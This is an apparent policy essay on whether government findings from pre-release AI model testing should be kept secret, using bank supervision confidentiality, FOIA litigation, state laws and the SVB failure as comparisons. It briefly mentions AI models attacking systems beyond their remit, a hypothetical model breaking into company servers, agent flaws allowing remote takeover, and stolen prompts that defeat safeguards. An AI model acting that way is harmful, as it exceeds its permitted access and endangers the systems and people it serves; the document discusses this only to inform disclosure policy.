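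Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers whatever another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. These statutes can be specific. For example, one on a Department of Justice list of statutes that courts have accepted protects the names of employees who complain to an inspector general. If the other statute forbids disclosure, the agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm, because Congress has already decided that the information should be withheld.

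One of these statutes, a 1959 law, is very broad. It protects information about the NSA's activities, and courts do not require the agency to prove that disclosure would cause harm. The same score could therefore be much easier to withhold if the NSA ran the test than if CAISI did. That makes the 1959 law the closest equivalent to Exemption 8 for AI findings.

### Protect Democracy's request

Protect Democracy was the nonprofit that received 132 nearly blank pages in September 2026. On August 7 it had sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that issued the June order against Anthropic. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the text of the August 2026 framework, the names of participants and the legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE,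 the software vulnerability clearinghouse created under the same executive order.

Protect Democracy asked for fast treatment because developers release new models every few weeks, and information about the review process could be out of date within weeks. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day deadline for answering the request for fast treatment. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

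The science office produced the 132 pages two weeks later. Marcus could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

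That refusal came on October 30, in a letter from ONCD on behalf of all four agencies. ONCD attached a Vaughn index, a list named after a 1973 case, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the exemption it claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

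| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |

The government can most easily defend withholding the draft order, since officials wrote it nine days before the President signed the final version. But the government also offered the draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so withholding it left Protect Democracy with no document explaining that authority.

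For the 28 messages, ONCD argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. A customer list is ordinary commercial information, so the Exemption 4 claim is plausible. But Protect Democracy wants to know whom the government cleared to use a model early, and clearing someone is a government decision. A judge might separate the commercial information from the government decision by ordering the release of any names that the partners or developers have already made public. The government could also disclose the number of partners without identifying any customer.

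The Exemption 3 claim looks weaker. It rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. A customer list does not describe a threat or a defense. Officials wrote the framework, so the Act seems unlikely to cover all seven pages, although some passages might repeat what companies had told them.

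That statute is also temporary. Protect Democracy points out that it lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026 unless Congress extended it. Information that companies share before a lapse stays protected, but a confidentiality rule for AI testing would be unreliable if its protection for new material depended on repeated short extensions.

Exemption 5 is difficult to apply for a different reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials shared a draft of the framework with companies, which sent back edits. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from outside parties pursuing their own interests as internal government communications. The final framework also appears to be a finished policy, but ONCD's letter also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which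 can protect final documents. If ONCD is relying on that privilege for the framework, it still has to explain how terms meant for companies count as confidential advice to the President.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

On August 3 a White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework, telling a reporter that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which reported the remark, noted that Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Protect Democracy makes the same argument in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) and says in its complaint that it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Yet in October ONCD claimed Exemption 1 for the whole framework, writing that disclosure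 could cause "grave damage to national security".

The official may have spoken loosely. The remark was about "things" in general, and an anonymous comment to a reporter does not settle a document's legal status.

Another possibility is that the framework quotes something classified, such as the threshold for a covered model. Even then, FOIA requires an agency to black out the exempt passages and release the rest if it can reasonably separate them. ONCD wrote that it could not release any part, which is hard to believe because the document's main subjects, including the 30 days of access and the selection of trusted partners, appear in a public executive order.

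Officials may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 classification order permits this only document by document, and only if the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official personally takes part or directs the work. A judge could ask who classified the framework, when and at what level. If it was already classified on July 31, the judge could also ask how officials could go through it with company staff on August 4, since everyone who learned classified details would normally have needed a clearance.

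Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims when it described the index on November 6. They remain the government's stated grounds for withholding the records, and a court may accept some and reject others.

### How a judge can check a claim of secrecy

When an agency refuses a FOIA request, a judge usually decides afresh whether the records can be withheld, reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify its refusal, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. But when the records are classified, judges tend to give considerable weight to officials' sworn explanations, because they feel poorly placed to predict harm to national security.

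The judge can ask for a better index or read the records in private. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to state what proportion of any mixed document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. ONCD could provide this information paragraph by paragraph for a seven-page framework.

Having to explain its redactions more fully can by itself lead an agency to disclose more. In an earlier Protect Democracy case, the U.S. District Court (2021) declined, with one exception, to read the disputed records and instead ordered the agency to explain its redactions better. The agency then released new versions of 12 records with less blacked out. But the case began in 2017, and the two sides were still arguing over the remaining redactions four years later.

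FOIA requests are slow even without a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record high in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request. A customer deciding whether to adopt a new model cannot wait that long. A lawsuit can still force the government to reveal standing rules such as the framework, but the statute should set a publication date for findings that people need when a model is released.

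### A broad exemption or a narrow one

Congress could copy Exemption 8 and replace "financial institutions" with "frontier AI developers". The new exemption would protect trade secrets, testers' opinions and unfixed weaknesses without requiring a separate argument for each. It would also cover the overall judgment, the testers' access to the model and old findings about repaired flaws, because all of these are "related to" a report. It might also cover criteria that appear in the file. A court could check whether a record belonged to the category and whether the agency had explained the harm of disclosure, but the category would be so broad that the court would have little else to examine.

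The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered a stricter clause in an amendment drafted in June 2026. It covered information that companies submit to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission. Agencies would have to withhold this information "without discretion", along with anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. In an AI testing law, such a clause could stop testers from publishing their own conclusions if they revealed something the developer had told them. The agency would not have to show harm, so a requester could argue only that the information fell outside the clause.

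A narrow exemption would instead list what the agency may withhold and for how long. It could adopt the defaults in the sample file. For example, protection for a working attack would end when the developer fixes the flaw or a final deadline passes. The exemption would also list what it never covers, such as the criteria. Congress would have to cite Exemption 3 in the text, because secrecy statutes enacted since 2009 generally do not qualify under that exemption unless they cite it.

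A court could check such a rule more easily than a claim about national security. The judge would ask whether the developer had installed the fix and whether the deadline had passed, which are both questions of fact. A narrow list might omit a new kind of hazard, but that risk seems acceptable because testers could rely on classification or another general exemption until Congress amended the law.

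A similar principle could separate standards from test details. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. The government would update the screen as models improved. A screen based on computing power would be simple to apply but could miss a small model with unusual cyber skills, so officials would need a way to add models individually.

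### What the EU protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain. This duty is meant to protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and audits, security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not prevent them from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

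This is closer to a list of protected interests than to the banks' protection for a whole class of documents. Officials could still withhold too much if they read the protection for inspections and audits broadly, since almost any criticism of how they ran a test might seem to affect the next one.

A separate 2001 regulation governs public requests for documents held by the European Commission. The Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, but it must release the document if an overriding public interest requires disclosure. It does not weigh that interest when it refuses on public security grounds. A requester can challenge a refusal in the EU's General Court. American law has no general equivalent of this balancing test. Under FOIA, a strong public interest in a model's safety does not defeat a valid trade secret claim.

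None of this helps if the information never reaches an authority. Developers of the most capable models have to report "serious" incidents, which Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, certain violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The institute notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. So if a model broke into a company's servers without causing any of the other harms, its developer might not have to report it, even if the details would help potential victims.

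### What federal bills would change

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) on July 21, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the NSA could not block the release or make the developer fix anything. The access would include the model's weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, and a developer that failed to comply would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

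The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models, so outsiders would know which models exist. But unless Congress provided otherwise, the 1959 statute would apply to the NSA's findings. The NSA could then withhold a harmless conclusion about a repaired weakness as easily as a dangerous method, because a court would mainly ask whether the record concerned the NSA's activities. Congress could avoid this by requiring the AI Risk Board, which the bill would create at NIST, to publish the conclusions while the NSA kept its methods secret.

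In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would instead let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would then see the testers' findings as evidence, perhaps under seal, before the government could act. But this check would apply only when the government tried to block a model, so it would not help someone requesting the findings on a model that officials had allowed. The draft would also override some state laws, possibly including rules that now require developers to publish safety information, although Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

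### What three states publish, collect and shield

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier developers. These laws mostly regulate what developers disclose about themselves, because the states, unlike CAISI, do not test models before release.

| Law | Made public | Reported to the state | Shield against records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments of models in internal use | A specific exemption for both kinds of report |
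| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Critical safety incidents | General exemptions include trade secrets and information that could endanger life or safety |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety frameworks | Critical safety incidents | General exemptions include trade secrets whose release would cause competitive harm |

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the state's emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. An earlier version would have made developers publish their assessments of models in internal use, but a committee analysis shows that this was changed to sending the state confidential summaries (California State Assembly, 2025). As a result, the public may learn least about models that developers use before any release, which are the source of the gravest future risks according to the LessWrong essay.

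California's exemption protects companies that report an incident while attackers could still exploit the cause. It has no expiry date, so it also keeps the report secret after the danger has passed. A court could check that a document was an incident report, but would have no reason to ask whether it was still sensitive. Beginning in 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary without company names.

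New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. New York's banking law keeps the department's bank examinations confidential, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to the AI developers the department oversees. If only the general exemptions from disclosure apply, a court would have to review each record's content, which reduces accidental secrecy but makes the outcome harder for a developer to predict.

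The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes the state's emergency management and homeland security office the receiving agency. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Public-records laws generally do not cover working papers that stay with a private auditor. An audit could therefore give the public a second opinion on a developer while leaving most of the evidence unavailable through records requests.

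California deals with a similar problem in the documents developers publish themselves. A developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years so that investigators can compare it with the published one.

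## Deciding who else may see the findings: Congress, auditors, partners and allies

An agency that can lawfully keep a finding from the public still has to decide whom to tell in private, and anyone it tells could leak it. The developer needs the finding to fix the problem, a congressional committee may want to know whether the testers are doing their job, and an allied government may need the finding to protect its own hospitals.

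In the earlier worked example, a developer was better off telling testers about a weakness only if the risk of a leak was below 4%. Suppose each organization that holds the file has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With eight holders the combined risk is about 3.9%, and with nine it is about 4.4%. The numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of holders, so a rule should limit what each recipient gets.

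### What the developer learns and what it may repeat

A bank routinely receives its own examination report, but under Executive Order 14409, AI developers are to receive their assessments only "as appropriate". In his June letter on CAISI, Budd (2026) interprets that phrase as leaving the decision to the Director of the NSA.

Usually only the developer can fix its model, so the agency should tell the developer about every weakness the testers find. The agency has better reasons to withhold any intelligence sources behind the test and the test questions themselves, which the developer could train its next model to answer.

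A bank must keep its examination report confidential, but AI developers often describe government tests in the reports they publish with new models, as Anthropic did with AISI's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take remote control of the systems the agent was working on. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

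The bank rule prevents selective quotation. Suppose testers examine a model for five dangers and it does badly on two. The developer could mislead customers by truthfully reporting only the other three results. Banning the developer from discussing the test would prevent this, but it would also stop the developer from warning customers about the two bad results.

A ban on disclosure can also shield the government from criticism. In a letter to four financial regulators, Hagerty (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee, says the FDIC told banks to "pause" or "refrain from providing" services involving digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The agency had labeled its letters CSI, so the banks could not publish them and had a harder time going to court or alerting Congress. Hagerty opposed the policy, but the secrecy would have caused the same problem if the policy had been wise. The FDIC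 released documents on the subject in February 2025, under new leadership.

If a similar duty of silence had covered the Commerce Department's order of June 12, Anthropic might have had to withdraw two models without telling customers why. Developers should therefore remain free to say that the government tested a model, to describe the model's weaknesses in general terms and to complain about how officials treated them. A developer that cites a good result should have to list every danger the testers examined, and the agency should be free to publicly correct a misleading account. Developers would still have to keep secret the test questions and any unrepaired flaws in other companies' software.

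A broader gag would also be legally risky. Banks have long accepted limits on what they can say about their examinations, but a new law that stopped AI companies from speaking truthfully about the government would invite a First Amendment challenge.

### Committees and individual members of Congress

FOIA states that it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so the bank supervision exemption does not justify refusing a committee's request for examination reports. If the agency resists, the committee can issue a subpoena. The executive branch reads the provision as covering committees, and chairs acting for them, but not members acting alone.

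Hagerty gives an example of how much this distinction can matter. In 2022 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City why it had revoked a firm's master account, which gives a firm direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment services. The bank's president refused to say, citing CSI. According to Toomey's staff, she had earlier acknowledged that the information was not CSI. Toomey was the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, but his party was in the minority, so he could not issue a subpoena on his own.

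Hagerty wants regulators to let a bank show CSI in confidence to any member of Congress or the Treasury Secretary, at the bank's discretion. This would have helped the banks that received the FDIC's letters on digital assets. But a bank would be more likely to show a senator an unfair criticism than a deserved one, so the senator would also need the agency's account. Any of the 535 voting members could also disclose the information in a floor speech, and the Constitution would protect them from prosecution or lawsuits for doing so.

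Neither bank agency has proposed the change Hagerty requested on Congress. The OCC would let banks share CSI with federal agencies under certain conditions, but it uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes Congress. The FDIC's list of recipients that need no prior approval also omits members of Congress.

It is unclear how much Congress has seen of the government's AI findings. Budd apparently had to rely on the press, since he cites a Wall Street Journal article as his source for the pause in CAISI's public reports. He wrote to the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, copying three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the NSA director. He asked for publication, not a private briefing.

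In a closed briefing, a senator could question officials about a finding too dangerous to publish. But the senator could not pass it on to a hospital in their home state, so a briefing cannot replace a public report.

Congressional access matters more when the public sees nothing. AI models have no equivalent of a bank's public balance sheet, so if testers went easy on a favored developer and published no results, a committee or an auditor might be the only outsider able to find out.

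Congress could require the agency to send a confidential summary of each test to the chair and senior minority member of each relevant committee. Sending it to both would avoid the problem Toomey had. The summary could leave out the prompts that defeat a safeguard, because a committee does not need them to judge whether the testers were competent or whether the government treated developers equally. A committee that suspected the testers had hidden something could ask to inspect the full file at the agency.

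### What auditors can reach

Congress also relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency. A 1978 statute lets the GAO audit the federal bank supervisors, but not review monetary policy. GAO staff can read a statistically meaningful sample of examination reports and the examiners' working papers. They generally may not disclose the identity of a bank that is still open, or of its customers. But the statute does not let officials use this restriction to withhold information from an authorized congressional committee.

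Each bank agency also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the agency's records. Inspectors general can check whether examiners followed their own procedures, and review supervision after some bank failures. The Treasury Secretary can cite national security to stop the department's inspector general from carrying out some audits, but must report this to Congress. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power.

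For AI testing, the auditors have to rely on more general laws. The GAO can demand records from any federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, which should cover CAISI's files. But the President can block access to records about activities designated as foreign intelligence, and to certain internal deliberations by certifying that their release would seriously impair the government's work. The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, so these exceptions could keep the GAO from seeing records of the most important decisions.

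The Commerce Department's inspector general can read CAISI's records, and the NSA's inspector general can read the NSA's. But the Treasury and CISA also take part in the process, and the White House offices that coordinate it have no inspector general. So no auditor has a clear right to follow a decision from the first test to the final approval. The government may not hold some of the evidence, since testers often work on the developer's computers and may take away only their results.

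An audit could be useful without revealing any attack. For example, the GAO might review a sample of 10 CAISI evaluations and find that testers followed their written method in nine, told the developer about every serious weakness in eight, and softened a conclusion in two after a call from a political office. The GAO could publish those counts without naming a model, and they would help readers judge how far to trust CAISI's other evaluations.

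Testers may write more guardedly if they expect auditors to read their notes, and auditors may not understand a difficult cyber test. Having the GAO read a sample of the files at the agency some months later would reduce disruption and the risk of a leak. Congress should write this right of access into any AI testing law and extend it to the NSA's part of the process. Otherwise, officials could keep files from the auditors by moving the work to the NSA.

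### What the FDIC and OCC would let banks share

Most disputes over CSI concern more ordinary recipients, such as a bank's consultants or a prospective buyer. The FDIC currently requires a bank to get permission for almost any outside disclosure, and the agency takes up to 20 working days to answer (Dailey, Taylor and Woodward 2026). The FDIC admits that it routinely approves many of these requests and that requiring approval for them seems to serve no significant purpose.

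In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC each proposed a list of recipients with whom a bank could share information without asking first. The lists overlap but differ in detail:

| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, meaning companies under common control with the bank | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement | The same, including foreign affiliates |
| Outside lawyers, auditors and other service providers | Allowed with an agreement | Allowed with an agreement if US-incorporated and under contract; the bank must log the kinds of information it shares |
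| Candidates for top executive posts | Allowed with an agreement, after a job offer | Allowed with an agreement during interviews, for one candidate per post at a time, with the board's approval |
| Majority shareholder | Allowed with an agreement | Undecided |
| Possible merger partners | Other insured banks only, up to three in five years unless the parties have signed a merger agreement | Up to three per transaction, during good-faith talks |
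| Nonprofits | Undecided | Allowed with an agreement, to publish combined anonymous data or, for trade associations, to argue for their members |

Under the FDIC's proposal, each disclosure has to be necessary or appropriate for the bank's business. The OCC would require each disclosure to be necessary or appropriate for "the efficacy of the supervision process". The OCC's test is narrower as written, although the OCC thinks a well-informed contractor or buyer is better able to fix a bank's problems.

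The agencies would rely heavily on the confidentiality agreements, which would allow the recipient to use the information only for the stated purpose and show it only to staff who needed it. Each agreement would name the agency as a beneficiary, so that the agency could sue the recipient directly for breaking it. The OCC would also require recipients to return or destroy the information when they finished with it.

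Under the OCC's proposal, service providers would also have to accept the agency's enforcement powers, as if the bank were doing the work itself. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), Simpson Thacher expects this term to be controversial because it could make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

The OCC does not expect to refer unauthorized disclosures to prosecutors, except in extraordinary circumstances, once it removes its reference to criminal penalties. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) notes that the FDIC has not proposed a similar deletion. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) warns that banks may have to be more careful even so. If a potential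 buyer used what it learned to profit from an unrelated deal, the OCC could ask whether the bank had controlled the information properly.

Both agencies would exclude a bank's own business records from confidential supervisory information while the bank holds them, much as the Federal Reserve already does. The OCC's proposed exception would not cover a document the bank wrote in response to supervision, or any passage that reveals the examiners' views. Simpson Thacher doubts that the new wording settles the harder cases, such as an internal memo that discusses a compliance problem.

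The same distinction would suit AI testing. A developer that runs its own cyber test should be free to publish the result, even if it also sent a copy to CAISI. A memo written after CAISI reported a flaw might mix the developer's experiments with the testers' conclusions. If an agreement restricts sharing those conclusions, it should let the developer remove the passages that contain them and share the rest. Otherwise, the agreement could keep ordinary engineering work secret just because the government had shown an interest in it.

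The agencies also propose to relax secrecy after 25 years. The FDIC would let a bank disclose information that old unless the agency objected, as long as the bank obeyed privacy and trade secret law. The OCC would release records that old in response to FOIA requests unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to withhold them. It reasons that most of the people involved will have left by then, and that old criticisms will reveal little about the bank's current condition. It has also asked whether to publish ratings and matters requiring attention sooner.

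Those reasons apply much sooner to AI, because a developer may replace a model within a year or two. A 25-year limit would keep most findings secret long after they stopped mattering to customers or rivals. The three-year review suggested earlier for trade secrets would suit AI better. Findings about models with public weights, or about biological weapons, may remain dangerous for longer, but an official should have to justify keeping them secret beyond three years.

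Neither proposal appears to be final yet. *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extends the FDIC's comment period by five weeks to October 5, which is also the OCC's deadline. Until the agencies adopt final rules, banks have to follow the current ones.

The Federal Reserve has moved more slowly. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced a review of its CSI rules in January 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that the review aimed to help banks coordinate against fraud and reduce the potential for supervisory abuse. It does not seem to have produced a formal proposal. If the other two agencies go ahead alone, a banking group with several regulators may have to follow different rules for similar documents.

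### Trusted partners and other companies

Trusted partners use a covered frontier model before its general release, so they may be the first harmed by its weaknesses. It is unclear whether they receive the test findings, because the August 2026 framework is unpublished and the government has withheld the records naming the partners. A power company about to connect a model to its computer systems has a strong claim to know that the model sometimes attacks systems it should leave alone.

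But a partner could exploit what it learns. A software company might learn of a flaw in a rival's model, or an investment firm might sell a developer's shares before the finding became public. Partners should therefore receive only the findings that affect their own use of the model, and they should be banned from trading on those findings or using them for any other purpose.

The bank agencies' plan to enforce confidentiality agreements directly would be especially useful here, because CAISI's agreements ordinarily bind only the developer. CAISI could ask the developer to put the same confidentiality terms in its contracts and every subcontract under them, and to name the government as a beneficiary. If a subcontractor then leaked a finding, the government could sue it without first showing that the developer was at fault.

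Not every company that asks for findings should get them. The OCC worries that a powerful service provider could make access to CSI a condition of serving a bank. Some AI developers depend on cloud companies that invest in them and also build competing models. Such a company could demand a developer's test results in return for computing power. The developer's agreement with CAISI could protect against this by allowing the developer to share only what the provider needs to keep the model secure.

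The OCC also wants to stop a possible merger partner from referring to CSI in any agreement with the bank. If a merger depended on the bank's next rating, the parties would have reason to press the examiners for a better one. A customer could create the same pressure by promising to buy an AI model only if CAISI's confidential report on it was favorable. Customers will take CAISI's published judgments into account, but CAISI could still forbid contracts that depend on unpublished ones.

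Sharing findings with nonprofits would be harder to do safely. The OCC imagines a university combining anonymous data from many banks to study a new risk, but the FDIC has asked how to stop readers from working out which bank the data describe. Anonymity would be even weaker with only a few leading AI developers, so a research group should expect either to see individual findings under strict terms or to receive only general trends.

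### Other government agencies

Bank supervisors share information with one another, but they try to control where it goes next. Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could give CSI to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC if the OCC did not object within 15 days. For other federal agencies the period would be 30 days, and the agency would first have to ask for the information and sign an agreement, enforceable by the OCC, not to disclose it. Hagerty wants banks to be able to volunteer CSI to the Treasury Secretary, but under the proposal the Treasury would have to ask for it.

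Agencies share AI findings from the start, because Executive Order 14409 involves the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and several other offices. If CAISI finds that a model can break into a common kind of medical device, for example, CISA can warn hospitals and the health regulators can contact manufacturers. But another agency might use the finding to punish the developer, which would discourage other developers from being candid.

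The OCC's waiting periods would be much too long for AI. The government gets access to a covered model up to 30 days before trusted partners do, so a 30-day objection period could last until the partners were already using the model. CAISI could instead share urgent findings immediately with agencies that protect possible victims, and give the developer a few days to comment on other transfers. In both cases, the receiving agency should promise in writing to use the finding only for the stated purpose, except in an emergency.

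### American testers first, allies later

American bank supervisors can share confidential information with foreign supervisors if doing so does not harm American interests and the foreign agency agrees to protect the information. Such sharing makes sense because a bank in one country may have branches in another. The OCC is more cautious about private recipients and would exclude foreign service providers, citing data security, the difficulty of enforcing confidentiality contracts abroad, and the growing volume and role of data in business.

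AI models cross borders even more easily than banks, and CAISI and AISI have tested several together. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

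A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies", and described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. Testing at home first has some advantages. The government can test a model against its classified benchmarks, and fewer people will know about any dangerous flaw before it is fixed. The government can also deal more easily with a company that is subject to its own laws.

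The disadvantage is that AISI may have no access before the release. It could test the public versions after September 22, but it would learn less from them than from unrestricted ones. Meanwhile, British hospitals and banks could start using the models without results from their own government's tests. AISI still publishes scores for named models while the American government is publishing little, so the world would also lose a second opinion.

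The two governments could compromise by dividing the 30 days. American testers could have a model to themselves for the first 15 days, leaving AISI the other 15, enough for its automated tests and a written report. If the first tests raised serious concerns, the Americans could ask for a short extension and give AISI the reason in confidence. This would give American testers their head start and still let AISI begin before the release.

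Sharing findings only partly substitutes for sharing the model. AISI could act on an American warning, but it could not check a reassuring result or look for dangers the Americans had missed. It would also depend on CAISI to be candid, and CAISI may need permission from other offices to share what it knows.

### When the testers leak

Supervisors can fail to protect information that they ask others to keep secret. The House Financial Services Committee (2023) wrote to Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell about leaks from his agency. The press had published details of proposed rules ten days before the official announcement, including some that committee members had requested and not received. Confidential supervisory information leaked the following month.

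In July 2026 the three bank agencies promised to handle the most sensitive files more carefully. They will review some of these files at the bank instead of copying them to government systems. If a material data breach may have exposed CSI, the agencies will tell the affected banks as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the law prevents this (FDIC, 2026).

Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that banks cannot enforce the agencies' promise to tell them within 72 hours about a breach at an agency. The agencies face no penalty for being late, while a binding rule requires banks to tell regulators about a serious breach of their own within 36 hours.

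For AI testers, even 72 hours could be too long. Suppose attackers steal prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and the testing agency discovers the theft on a Friday evening. Under the bank agencies' promise, it could wait until Monday evening to tell the developer. The attackers would have the whole weekend to use the prompts, even though the developer might have been able to block them within hours.

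An AI testing agreement should require the agency to warn the developer as soon as it suspects that someone has stolen a working attack. For less dangerous material, such as a tester's opinions, a 72-hour deadline may be reasonable. If the stolen file describes a flaw in another company's software, the agency should warn that company too. It should also reconsider what it has withheld from the public, because once attackers have the details, secrecy mainly keeps those details from people who need them to defend themselves.

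Testers can also limit what could be stolen from them by following the bank agencies' example and leaving the most sensitive material, such as a model's weights or the design of its filters, on the developer's computers. But the developer could later delete or change the evidence. To guard against this, the developer could keep a sealed copy for an agreed period, while the testers kept a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration. An auditor could then check the original evidence years later without the government having stored it.

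## Disclosing findings after an incident

Secrecy about a model's weaknesses is harder to defend once one of them has led to an incident. The same is true of a bank's examination reports after the bank fails. Its depositors can no longer run, so the main reason for keeping the reports secret is gone. People also want to know whether the supervisors saw the problem coming and what they did about it, and nobody outside the agency can find out without the confidential files.

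Some reasons for secrecy remain after a bank fails, because its customers still have a claim to privacy and bad news about one bank can frighten depositors at others. On April 28, 2023, the Federal Reserve published its files on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had already failed, but kept its files on surviving banks confidential. Another weak bank, First Republic, had already been losing deposits for weeks, and regulators closed it three days after the publication.

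### What outsiders learned about Silicon Valley Bank

California's banking regulator closed SVB on March 10, 2023. Three days later Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review, which the Fed published 49 days after the failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote the review. They could interview colleagues and read the supervisory record and internal communications. They warned that they were writing quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

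After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve posted documents from its supervision of the bank, explaining that its Board had decided the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) reports that there were more than two dozen documents, including supervisory letters and examination results.

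SVB's public accounts already showed that its long-term bonds had lost value as interest rates rose, but outsiders could not see how supervisors judged the bank. After it failed, they learned that SVB had ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and that the Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019. In November 2021 examiners had found weaknesses in SVB's plan for raising cash in an emergency, and the bank had only partly fixed them when it failed 16 months later. Some of the warnings also reached the press, including a 2022 review that, according to Good Morning America, rated the bank deficient for governance and controls.

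The count of 31 open findings is a little misleading by itself. Reuters listed the findings by date, and the latest were about outside suppliers and information security, which did not cause the bank to fail. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, admits that supervisors missed some of the key issues.

Outsiders could use the documents to dispute the Federal Reserve's own explanation. Barr partly blamed a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that May, a witness disagreed, arguing that examiners had been "plenty assertive" about the wrong risks. But bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, noted that it is hard to tell whether SVB's supervision was unusual while other banks' files stay secret. Readers would have the same difficulty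 if an AI agency published its file on only one model. The agency could help them by also publishing how many serious weaknesses its testers usually find in comparable models.

### A review that the agency cannot refuse

The Federal Reserve released those documents in April without a statute requiring it to, but section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act does require a later review. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must examine that supervision, explain why the loss happened and recommend ways to prevent another. The inspector general must finish within six months of learning that the loss is that large.

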